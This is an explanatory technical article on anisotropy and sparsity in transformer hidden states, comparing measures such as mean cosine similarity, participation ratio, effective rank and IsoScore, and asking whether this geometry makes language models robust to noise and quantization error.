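# Anisotropy and Sparsity in Transformer Hidden States, and Their Effect on Robustness to Noise

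## Hidden states, noise and the claim in question

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It represents each token of text (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer of the network revises. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Its entries are called coordinates, and large models use thousands of them. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 61 layers and hidden states with 7,168 coordinates.

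Transformer hidden states are vectors that use the available space very unevenly, a property called anisotropy. Its opposite is isotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated pieces of text get vectors pointing in similar directions, and links this crowding to a few dominant directions. A related property, sparsity, means that only a few entries of a vector are far from zero.

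Researchers first treated anisotropy as a flaw, because it is hard to judge how similar two texts are when all the vectors look alike. But anisotropy could also protect a model from noise. If the model uses only a few of its directions, random noise should fall mostly on the others, where it can do little damage.

### One token's path through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model looks up each token, including the last one, "is", in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 rows in DeepSeek-V4). The row for "is" becomes the starting value of that token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later step adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth,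 the stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, the attention block moves information between positions. It computes a weight for "is" and each token before it, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. This is how information about France reaches the last position. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models.

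Before either block sees the stream, a normalisation layer rescales it. With h for the hidden state that enters a layer, the two steps are:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

The usual normalisation today is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Without the learned factors, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13), so a block receives the direction of the hidden state and almost nothing about its length. The original transformer normalised after each addition, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists normalisation before each block, or pre-norm, as the choice of GPT-2 and all modern language models. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise each block's output.

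After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) describes the whole forward pass this way. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three would leave these probabilities unchanged, as would any disturbance that raises every logit by the same amount.

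This architecture alone has some consequences for noise. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists until a later layer removes it, and the same must hold for an error. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the hidden state also grows with depth under pre-norm. An error of fixed size is therefore a smaller share of a late state than of an early one. Because normalisation discards length, an error exactly along the direction of the hidden state leaves the next block's input unchanged, although it does change the relative weight of later additions to the stream.

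Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 makes the stream four times as wide and gives each layer a learned mixture of the four parts. Kimi's developers replace the sum with attention over the outputs of earlier layers. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models used in many experiments keep the plain sum.

### Comparing vectors and outputs

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which here is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). When hidden states lie in a narrow cone, most pairs of them have a high cosine similarity.

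The variance along a direction measures how widely a set of vectors spreads in that direction. It is the variance of the vectors' dot products with a vector of length 1 in that direction. For the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the variance is 2.5 along either coordinate axis, 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling diagonal. The rising diagonal is the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, and accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance. The falling diagonal is the second principal component, the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first.

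Neither component lies along a coordinate axis, and a transformer's dominant directions need not either. Elhage and colleagues observe that, if we ignore normalisation, rotating the residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour.

The KL divergence is the usual measure of how much a disturbance changes the model's output probabilities. It sums, over all tokens, the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of original to new. If the model was split 50–50 between two tokens, a shift to 60–40 gives a KL divergence of 0.02, a shift to 90–10 gives 0.51, and no shift gives zero. The sensitivity of a direction is how much the output changes for a push of a given size along it.

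### What can count as noise

In the simplest case, noise is a set of random numbers added to a hidden state. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) models every layer's output as carrying noise drawn from N(0, σ²I), so each coordinate gets an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This noise is isotropic, meaning its expected size is the same in every direction.

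Dropout is also random. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, apply both dropout and Gaussian noise to the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. They stress that the two are not interchangeable, even though neither pushes in any particular direction on average. They differ because the error from dropout depends on the size of the entry. For an entry of size x, the error has variance x²p/(1 − p), so large entries receive large errors and an entry at zero receives none.

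Rounding error comes from quantization, which means storing numbers with few bits. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, and DeepSeek-V4 uses four bits for the weights of its experts. These are MLP sub-blocks, only a few of which run for each token. The error is deterministic, since the same input always produces the same error, but engineers often model it as random. Its size depends on the range the 16 values have to cover, so a single very large entry can widen the gaps between those values for every number that shares its scale.

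Hardware faults are more erratic. A flipped bit may change a number very slightly or by many orders of magnitude, depending on which bit flips. Analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as voltage, tend to introduce small errors throughout the computation.

Typing errors and rewordings are noise only in a loose sense. They change the tokens in the prompt, so the resulting change in a hidden state is the difference between two states that the model computed in the ordinary way. There is no particular reason to expect that difference to resemble a random draw.

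### The claim and its three premises

The protective reading of anisotropy amounts to an argument:

1. Hidden states use few of the directions in their space.
2. Noise is spread evenly over all directions.
3. The directions that hidden states use are the ones that later layers read.

It follows that most noise falls in directions the model doesn't use, and does no harm. If hidden states were confined to 100 of 7,168 directions, only 1.4 per cent of the expected squared length of isotropic noise would fall in those 100.

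Earlier work on simple classifiers makes a similar argument. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved that, for classifiers built on linear functions, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the most damaging perturbation before it changes the decision, where d is the number of dimensions. With 7,168 dimensions, that factor is about 85. The result requires no assumption about how the data are spread. It holds because the classifier depends on few directions, which suggests that anisotropy of the hidden states may matter less than the argument implies.

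A recent version concerns activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, collected hidden states from a Llama and a Qwen model over 200 prompts and counted the directions with more than negligible variance. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. All the rest, which they put at 86 to 94 per cent of the space, they called semantically inert, with "no measurable change in output logits". (Their formula applied to their own counts gives about 98.5 per cent for Llama and 93 to 94 per cent for Qwen; the printed percentages fit a width of 1,000.)

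This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. With one hidden state per prompt, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions, regardless of the model. More seriously, the count describes only where hidden states vary, so it doesn't show how later layers respond to changes in the remaining directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions in which hidden states vary are the same ones that later layers respond to. Their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. In Qwen, adding a random vector orthogonal to the steering vector and of equal length changed the logits about as much as steering did.

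Whether hidden states use few directions depends on what "use" means. A feature that matters in one text out of ten thousand adds almost nothing to the variance, but the model may depend heavily on it for that text. The cone is also ambiguous, because hidden states that share one large component will all point in similar directions, even though they could still spread widely once that component is subtracted.

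Isotropic noise is, by definition, spread evenly across directions when it is added. Attention and MLP blocks then process it along with everything else, and the errors in their outputs lie in the directions those blocks write to. Other disturbances are uneven from the start. *Activation Denoising* (2026) models rounding error as noise on a Llama model's activations. Evenly spread noise was a useful model in one setting but failed in another, where noise scaled to each coordinate worked. The paper's explanation is that the activations in the second setting probably contained more outliers.

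A block "reads" a direction if its input matrices respond to it. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) lists these matrices as the query, key and value matrices in attention, and the gate and up matrices in a common form of MLP. Separate output matrices write to the stream, and they need not favour the same directions as the input matrices. A model may therefore write very large values in directions to which its later layers barely respond. *Which the Eye Fears* proposes this mismatch as the explanation for some of the most extreme values in hidden states. The opposite mismatch would be worse for robustness, because later layers could respond strongly to directions in which ordinary hidden states have very small components, and even slight noise there would stand out.

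The size of the space also doesn't guarantee that any direction has no effect. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads per layer, each with queries of 128 numbers, for a total of 4,096, which is exactly the width of its residual stream. In principle, one layer's query matrices could respond to every direction. We therefore have to measure at the output whether a direction matters. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) do this in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* by pushing a hidden state equally far along directions they expect to be sensitive and directions they expect to be neutral, then comparing the KL divergence each push causes.

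Even if all three premises hold, "most noise does no harm" is only a claim about proportions. *Q-WAM* (2026) examined four-bit rounding in a robot-control model and found that the rounding error was close to isotropic. The subspace that mattered for the robot's actions received a median of 3.1 per cent of the error's squared length, as chance predicts, but that 3.1 per cent accounted for 97 per cent of the estimated damage. Whether the damage is tolerable depends on both the total amount of noise and the share that falls in the subspace that matters.

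### Where the answer matters

This question matters most directly to chip and model designers. Four-bit weights save memory, and if the geometry of hidden states makes most rounding error harmless, engineers can round without worrying much about where the error falls. Otherwise, they have to find the sensitive directions and protect them, as Q-WAM does. Analog hardware raises the same issue both during and after training, and *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) includes tests of how sensitive transformer training is to numerical precision.

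Some developers add noise on purpose during training. Dropout has long been used to keep a network from relying too heavily on particular units, and *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) injects noise during fine-tuning to try to reduce false statements. The effect of this training depends on whether the noise changes anything that later layers use.

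Interpretability researchers often replace or shift a hidden state and infer its role from the change in behaviour, using a random vector as the control. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) transplants hidden states to recover correct answers, then repeats the transplant with the state gradually rotated towards a random direction while its length stays fixed. Success fell steadily, to 20.7 per cent once the direction was fully random. This is good evidence that the content of the state matters. But if random directions mostly have little effect for geometric reasons, a random vector is easy to outperform. A stricter control would disturb the state along directions that real hidden states occupy.

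## How anisotropy and sparsity are measured

To test the first premise, that hidden states use few directions, we need a way to count those directions. The literature contains many such counts, partly because researchers use "anisotropy" for several properties. The vectors may share an offset, so their mean lies far from the origin and they all lean the same way. They may have a concentrated covariance, with most of their variance in a few directions. Or they may have a few large coordinates, a property that depends on the choice of axes. Real hidden states can combine these properties, but each can occur without the others.

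Two invented clouds of points in 100 dimensions illustrate the difference between offset and concentration. Cloud A has a mean vector of length 10 and an independent variance of 1 in every coordinate, so it is offset from the origin but not concentrated in any direction. Cloud B has a mean of zero and is concentrated along one direction, with a variance of 100 there and 1 in each of the other 99. Whether either cloud has large coordinates depends on its orientation relative to the coordinate axes. If Cloud A's mean is (10, 0, ..., 0), one coordinate has a much larger mean than the rest, but if it is (1, 1, ..., 1), all the coordinates have the same mean. If Cloud B's long direction runs along the diagonal, every coordinate has the same variance, 1.99.

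Only Cloud B supports the noise argument. Cloud A's vectors may be similar to each other, but they spread equally in all 100 directions, leaving no unused directions for noise to fall into.

### Cosine similarity between random tokens

The best-known measure is the mean cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used it to compare three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh ran sentences through each model, kept words that appeared in at least five contexts, and averaged the cosine over 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors for each layer. Ethayarajh took a value near 1 as evidence that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and also used it as a baseline for other similarities. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word suggests that context hardly matters if random words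 average 0, but if random words average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than random words are.

In Cloud A, two independent vectors have an expected dot product of 100, the squared length of the mean. Each vector has an expected squared length of 200, with 100 from the mean and 100 from the variance. The mean cosine is therefore about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees. In Cloud B, the mean cosine is about 0 because every vector is as likely as its negative, so positive and negative cosines cancel. Individual pairs in Cloud B are still often far from a right angle, with a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.35, compared with 0.10 for an isotropic cloud of the same dimension.

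If we scale every vector to length 1 and average them, the squared length of that average equals the mean cosine over all pairs, apart from a negligible contribution from pairing each vector with itself. The mean cosine therefore measures offset and gives no separate information about variance.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *IsoScore* with a ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud. As they moved its mean away from the origin, keeping its variance equal in every direction, the cosine score went from fully isotropic towards fully anisotropic. They concluded that the mean cosine does not measure isotropy at all. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Ethayarajh calls vectors isotropic when their directions are uniformly distributed, and Rudman and colleagues when their covariance is proportional to the identity matrix. Cloud A meets only the second definition,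 and Cloud B meets neither, even though its mean cosine indicates isotropy.

Rudman and colleagues also found lower cosines than earlier studies. They attributed the difference to sampling noise, since they used 250,000 pairs and others used as few as 1,000. That explanation seems doubtful, because the standard error of a mean cosine over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. A different choice of text or tokens is a more likely cause of any large gap.

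Because a dot product is a sum over coordinates, the mean cosine splits into one contribution per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, define the contribution of coordinate i to the similarity of x and y as

x_i y_i / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

and average it over 500,000 pairs of tokens drawn from Wikipedia articles. In the most extreme layer they examined, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99 per cent of the total. For Cloud A with mean (10, 0, ..., 0), the first coordinate supplies essentially the whole 0.5. With mean (1, 1, ..., 1), each coordinate supplies 0.005. The geometry is the same in both cases, so an even breakdown doesn't show that the offset is small or complicated. It may just be at an angle to the axes.

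A coordinate with zero mean and large variance contributes almost nothing to the average cosine but also affects which pairs look most similar, whereas one with a large constant value raises every cosine but barely changes that ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test, in which they removed the top one, three or five coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. This test detects coordinates that have both a mean far from zero and a large variance. However, they chose which coordinates to remove by average contribution, so if Cloud B's long direction lay along a coordinate axis, that coordinate would be removed only by chance.

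### The spectrum of the covariance

Measures of concentration start from the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the list of its eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ... ≥ λ_n. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component. Cloud A has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1, while cloud B has one equal to 100 and 99 equal to 1.

The simplest summary is the top component's share of the variance, λ₁ / Σλ. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) computes it by subtracting the mean from each batch of at least 4,096 vectors, taking the singular values, dividing the largest squared value by the sum of squares, and averaging over batches. The share is 1 per cent for Cloud A and 100/199, or about 50 per cent, for Cloud B. It doesn't depend on how the remaining variance is distributed, so a cloud confined to two directions of equal variance would also score 50 per cent.

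Other measures turn the whole spectrum into a number of directions. Del Giudice (2020) defines this effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. The participation ratio is one version:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio (PR) equals D if D eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero. For Cloud B it is 199² / (100² + 99), or about 3.9. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe it as a soft count, because an extra, very small eigenvalue raises the rank of a matrix by one but barely changes the PR. They also cite a rule of thumb that the top PR components typically explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. In Cloud B the top four explain only 52 per cent, because the remaining variance is spread thinly over many components.

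Effective rank gives such a tail more weight. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the idea for signal processing, as an extension of matrix rank to values between whole numbers. In the form that matches the other measures here, we divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares p_i, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The effective rank of Cloud B is about 19.7. Some researchers instead count the components needed to reach 90 per cent of the variance, which for Cloud B is 81. The participation ratio, the effective rank and this count therefore give 4, 20 and 81 directions for the same cloud, and all three are correct. The participation ratio is not a literal count of the directions in use, because the other 96 per cent of directions, where 96 per cent of isotropic noise falls, hold about half of the cloud's variance. The effective rank of Cloud B rises to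 88 if it is calculated from the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, instead of from the eigenvalues themselves.

All these counts also ignore the total amount of variance. For example, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) studied text embeddings of 750 metaphors from language models on each of 12 topics. Within each model, the metaphors about time were more tightly bunched than those on any other topic. But time was one of the two most varied topics by effective rank and participation ratio, because its small variance was spread across many directions.

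IsoScore, the measure that Rudman and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the mean cosine, takes several steps:

1. Rotate the data onto its principal components and list the n variances.
2. Rescale this list so that its length as a vector is √n.
3. Take its distance from the list (1, 1, ..., 1) and divide by √(2(n − √n)), the largest distance possible. Call the result δ.
4. Estimate the number of dimensions in use as k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n.
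5. Report (k − 1)/(n − 1), which runs from 0 for a line to 1 for an isotropic cloud.

IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio (PR). Step 3 gives δ²(n − √n) = n − √n Σλ / √(Σλ²). When we substitute this into step 4, everything cancels except (Σλ)² / Σλ², so k is the participation ratio. IsoScore is therefore (PR − 1)/(n − 1), which is 1 for Cloud A and 0.03 for Cloud B. It has the properties that Rudman and colleagues tested for, such as not changing when the mean moves, but like the participation ratio, it is insensitive to long tails. Dividing by the width also makes models harder to compare. Hidden states with a participation ratio of 100 have an IsoScore of 0.048 in a model with 2,048 coordinates and 0.024 in one with 4,096.

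Papers can use the same name for different formulas. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes IsoScore as the KL divergence between the eigenvalue shares and a uniform distribution. This is 0 for an isotropic cloud and log n for a line, so it rises with anisotropy, the opposite of the original IsoScore. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, define anisotropy as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 100 for Cloud B. They add a small constant α to every eigenvalue to avoid dividing by zero. When there are fewer tokens than coordinates, the smallest eigenvalue becomes α, so the choice of α largely determines the ratio.

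The table gives the exact values for the two clouds. Its first column, calculated without subtracting Cloud A's mean, shows how an offset can be mistaken for concentration.

| Measure | Cloud A, mean left in | Cloud A, centred | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of top component | 51% | 1% | 50% |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 100 | 3.9 |
| Effective rank (eigenvalues) | 19.4 | 100 | 19.7 |
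| Components for 90% of variance | 80 | 90 | 81 |
| IsoScore (centres the data itself) | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

### Local intrinsic dimension

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data extend close to a point. A thin wire bent through a room has variance in three directions, but its local intrinsic dimension is one. The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points lie on a d-dimensional surface and have uniform density nearby, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the cumulative distribution F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d). The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, about 1.07 in ten and about 1.007 in a hundred. Razzhigaev and colleagues estimate d by computing μ for every point and fitting a line through the origin to −log(1 − F) against log μ. They shuffle the vectors before batching them to reduce correlations between neighbours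 from the same passage.

Stretching a cloud doesn't change its local dimension. Rudman and colleagues estimated a local dimension of 2.0 for a flat Gaussian cloud even when one variance was 75 times the other. With enough points, Clouds A and B would both have a local dimension of 100, but in practice that would take an enormous sample. The estimator they tested, a different one based on maximum likelihood, gave estimates that were too low by a growing amount as the dimension increased.

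Noise causes the opposite error. Chun and colleagues added noise to an artificial curved surface of known dimension and found that TwoNN substantially overestimated the dimension. Each point's two nearest neighbours are so close to it that noise dominates the distances TwoNN uses. They instead computed a corrected participation ratio within a small ball around each point, which recovered the true dimension as the ball shrank.

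A low local dimension is weak support for the noise argument, because the few directions in which hidden states vary near one point may differ from those near another. Together, these directions may cover most of the space, and a later layer would then have to respond to all of them.

### Sparsity depends on the axes

Sparsity concerns the individual entries of a vector. For example, a vector might have 100 entries, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1 or −1, with signs that make the mean close to zero. Its squared length is 199.

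The most direct measure of sparsity counts the entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. For a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1, a threshold of 5 gives a count of 1. Multiplying the vector by 6 raises the count to 100, although the relative sizes of the entries haven't changed. Since hidden states tend to grow with depth, a fixed threshold can make later layers look denser just because their entries are larger. Setting the threshold to a multiple of the vector's root mean square avoids this.

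The share of energy in the top k entries is the sum of the k largest squares divided by the sum of all squares. Here the top entry holds 50 per cent. Scaling the vector doesn't change this share, but the measure needs a baseline, because the largest tenth of the entries in an ordinary Gaussian vector hold about 44 per cent of its energy.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and this vector has about 25. When the mean is zero, kurtosis equals the number of entries divided by the participation ratio of the squared entries, so the largest entries dominate it as well. A zero-mean vector with ten entries of equal magnitude and ninety exact zeros has a kurtosis of only 10, though it is very sparse in the ordinary sense.

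Kurtosis also depends on which numbers go into it. The kurtosis across one token's coordinates will be high if one coordinate is far larger than the rest. The kurtosis of that coordinate across many tokens may be ordinary if it is large at every token, and very high if it is large only at the first.

A vector's sparsity depends on the axes used to describe it. A rotation can turn half of the example vector's entries into 1.41 and the other half into −1.41 without changing its length. No entry then exceeds 5, the top entry holds 1 per cent of the energy, and the kurtosis is 1. A random rotation would typically leave about 7 per cent of the energy in the top entry and a kurtosis near 3.

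Rotating a whole cloud of hidden states by a rotation R turns its covariance matrix Σ into RΣRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, and preserves all dot products. The mean cosine, top share, participation ratio, effective rank and IsoScore therefore stay the same, and only the breakdown by coordinate changes.

A common remedy for anisotropy, recommended by Timkey and van Schijndel, is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes Cloud B perfectly isotropic if its long direction lies on an axis, but not if it lies on the diagonal. In that case, standardising divides every coordinate by the same 1.41, so the long direction keeps half of the variance.

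### Centring, tokens, layers and sample size

Centring means subtracting the mean vector before measuring anything. Without it, Cloud A's spectrum has one value of 101 and 99 ones, which is almost identical to Cloud B's. Centred and uncentred measurements are both common. Razzhigaev and colleagues centre their data, whereas *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) computes the same ratio from a prompt's raw hidden states and also calls it anisotropy. The centred spectrum is the right one for finding the directions in which hidden states differ, because an offset shared by all tokens doesn't distinguish them.

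Centring vectors before computing cosines helps when comparing particular tokens. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, subtracts the mean before looking for the nearest neighbours of words in the embedding matrices of six models. But the mean cosine after centring can't show that a cloud is isotropic, because it is close to zero for almost any cloud. Rudman and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier work that subtracted the mean and reported improved isotropy. Centring can also mean either subtracting each coordinate's mean over the tokens, which removes the shared offset, or subtracting each token's mean over its coordinates, which doesn't. Chun and colleagues note that the two generally give different dimensions.

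The choice of tokens can matter even more, because the first token in a prompt often has a hidden state far longer than the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the top component's share of an uncentred spectrum is at least M/(M + R), where M is the squared length of the first token's state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share is higher still if the other states partly align with the first. For example, if the first token's state has length 100 and the other 999 states have length 1, the top share is at least 10,000/10,999, or 91 per cent, even if those 999 vectors are perfectly isotropic. Subtracting the mean barely reduces this share, because one vector in a thousand moves the mean only slightly.

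That token would barely affect the mean cosine, because cosines ignore length and only 0.2 per cent of the pairs include it. The same prompt can therefore have a spectrum dominated by one direction and a mean cosine near zero.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested how much the first token contributes in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output at that token only, which kept its hidden state to an ordinary size. The entropy of the spectrum, which appears in the exponent of the effective rank, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 in later layers instead of falling to 0.02. Pooling many prompts wouldn't dilute the first token's effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, after a particular layer, this token's state points in almost the same direction whatever the input, so every new prompt adds another large vector along the same line.

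The simplest remedy is to report the result with and without the first token. Another is to scale every state to length 1 before computing the spectrum, which also makes the states closer to what attention and MLP blocks receive after normalisation.

These choices can reverse a conclusion about which layers are compressed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used all the tokens of a prompt and found strong compression in the middle layers of Llama 3. Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, centred the data, and compared up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They found that dimensionality rises towards the middle layers of a Llama 3 model and then falls. Both results can be correct, and the first token, which Chun and colleagues left out, probably explains much of the difference. Researchers should also measure each layer separately, because if they pool layers,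 the longer vectors of the late layers will dominate the covariance, and differences between the layers' means will look like variation between tokens.

Sample size has a large and predictable effect on the participation ratio. When a researcher observes every coordinate but only P inputs, the law that Chun and colleagues derive for vectors of similar length implies roughly

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/PR_true

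If hidden states use 100 directions, the measured value is about 67 with 200 inputs and about 91 with 1,000. With the 200 prompts that Venkatesh and Kurapath used, even a perfectly isotropic cloud in 4,096 dimensions would appear to use only about 191 directions.

The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of matrix entries, and the bias comes from products in which the same input appears twice. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over products of entries from different inputs. On small samples from Llama 3, the ordinary estimate was far too low, although it kept the broad pattern across layers. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) addresses instability with IsoScore*, a variant of IsoScore that blends the sample covariance with another covariance matrix before computing the score. Without the blending, the two scores are identical.

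Averaging over contexts can produce an error in the other direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's states over a limited number of contexts. Each mean has an estimation error, roughly equal in all directions, which adds about the same small amount to every eigenvalue. Suppose the true variance in a 1,000-dimensional space is 1 in ten directions and 0 elsewhere. Adding 0.01 to the variance in every direction raises the participation ratio from 10 to 39. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between them, so that the independent errors cancel on average.

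## How narrow the cone is and why it forms

Published mean cosine similarities range from near 0 to 0.9999. Much of this variation arises because some researchers compared single tokens, some compared averages over whole sentences, and some measured embedding tables instead of hidden states.

### From word vectors to transformers

The unevenness predates transformers and also appears in far simpler models. Mu and Viswanath (2018) studied word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. As Shravan recounts, they found that the vectors shared a large mean (the offset) and a few dominant principal components (the concentration), which encoded a word's frequency more than its meaning.

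Ethayarajh found the same anisotropy in word vectors that depend on context. In GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between the vectors of random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose close to 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo vectors were also anisotropic, generally more so in the upper layers. ELMo is a recurrent network with no self-attention, so the first measurements already gave some reason to doubt that self-attention alone causes anisotropy.

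Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that a single global figure hides finer structure. They found that hidden states form separate clusters or lie on low-dimensional surfaces, and that random pairs within a cluster have a cosine near zero once the cluster's own mean is subtracted. The offset therefore lies in the cluster means. The result is weaker evidence that the clusters are internally isotropic, because subtracting the mean by itself brings cosines near zero.

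### Current models, layer by layer

In decoders, the transformers that generate text from left to right, variance tends to be most concentrated in the middle layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon, Llama 2 and OPT models and computed the top component's share of the variance at each layer. Across layers, this share followed a bell-shaped curve in all the decoders and a much flatter one in encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions.

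Much of the bell's height may come from the first token of each text, whose hidden state has a very large norm. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't exclude this token from their measurements.

The mean cosine between hidden states, which ignores their length, changes across layers in a similar way in several model families. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compares random pairs of hidden states in BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. In all four families, the mean cosine rises quickly after the input, stays high through most of the network and drops sharply in the last two layers. It reaches 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. If every state has length 1, a mean cosine of 0.99 means that differences between tokens account for only 1 per cent of the squared length.

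The same paper reports an effective dimensionality of 2 at one intermediate layer of each of five Qwen3 models, whose hidden states have between 1,024 and 5,120 coordinates. A model could hardly predict text from two numbers, so most of what these layers represent must lie in directions with very little variance. This is a problem for the noise argument, which assumes that those directions are unused.

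The mean cosine is much lower in other models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last token's state across different prompts. It finds a mean cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change between layers. Earlier work found that cosines rise with depth in Llama, but it compared tokens from the same prompt, which share a context. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports a different pattern for Llama models, with a jump at the second layer, a fall, a level middle and a rise towards the end. Cones are therefore common, but their width and how they change across layers vary between model families.

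Vectors can be concentrated in a subspace even when their mean cosine is low. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that, over 4,096 tokens, what each layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream falls mostly within about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Additions by adjacent layers at different tokens had a mean cosine of −0.004, so they shared almost no offset. Their cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Two layers would produce that spread if both wrote evenly to the same 940 or so directions.

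The hidden states of wider models also do not necessarily spread over more directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) removes the direction of the predicted token from each hidden state in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, then computes the participation ratio of the highest-variance directions that remain. In these models, the ratio does not rise with width. However, it was measured on particular sets of prompts, and more varied prompts can bring out more directions.

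### How the geometry changes during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured checkpoints saved during training. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the top component's share grew and then levelled off, while local intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply at first and declined later. They interpret this rise and fall as a model spreading information out before compressing it into more compact concepts. The turning point did not track the learning-rate warm-up, the initial period in which the step size grows. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher dimension than the similarly sized Bloom-1.1B, both at its peak and at the end of training, so architecture or training recipe also affects dimension.

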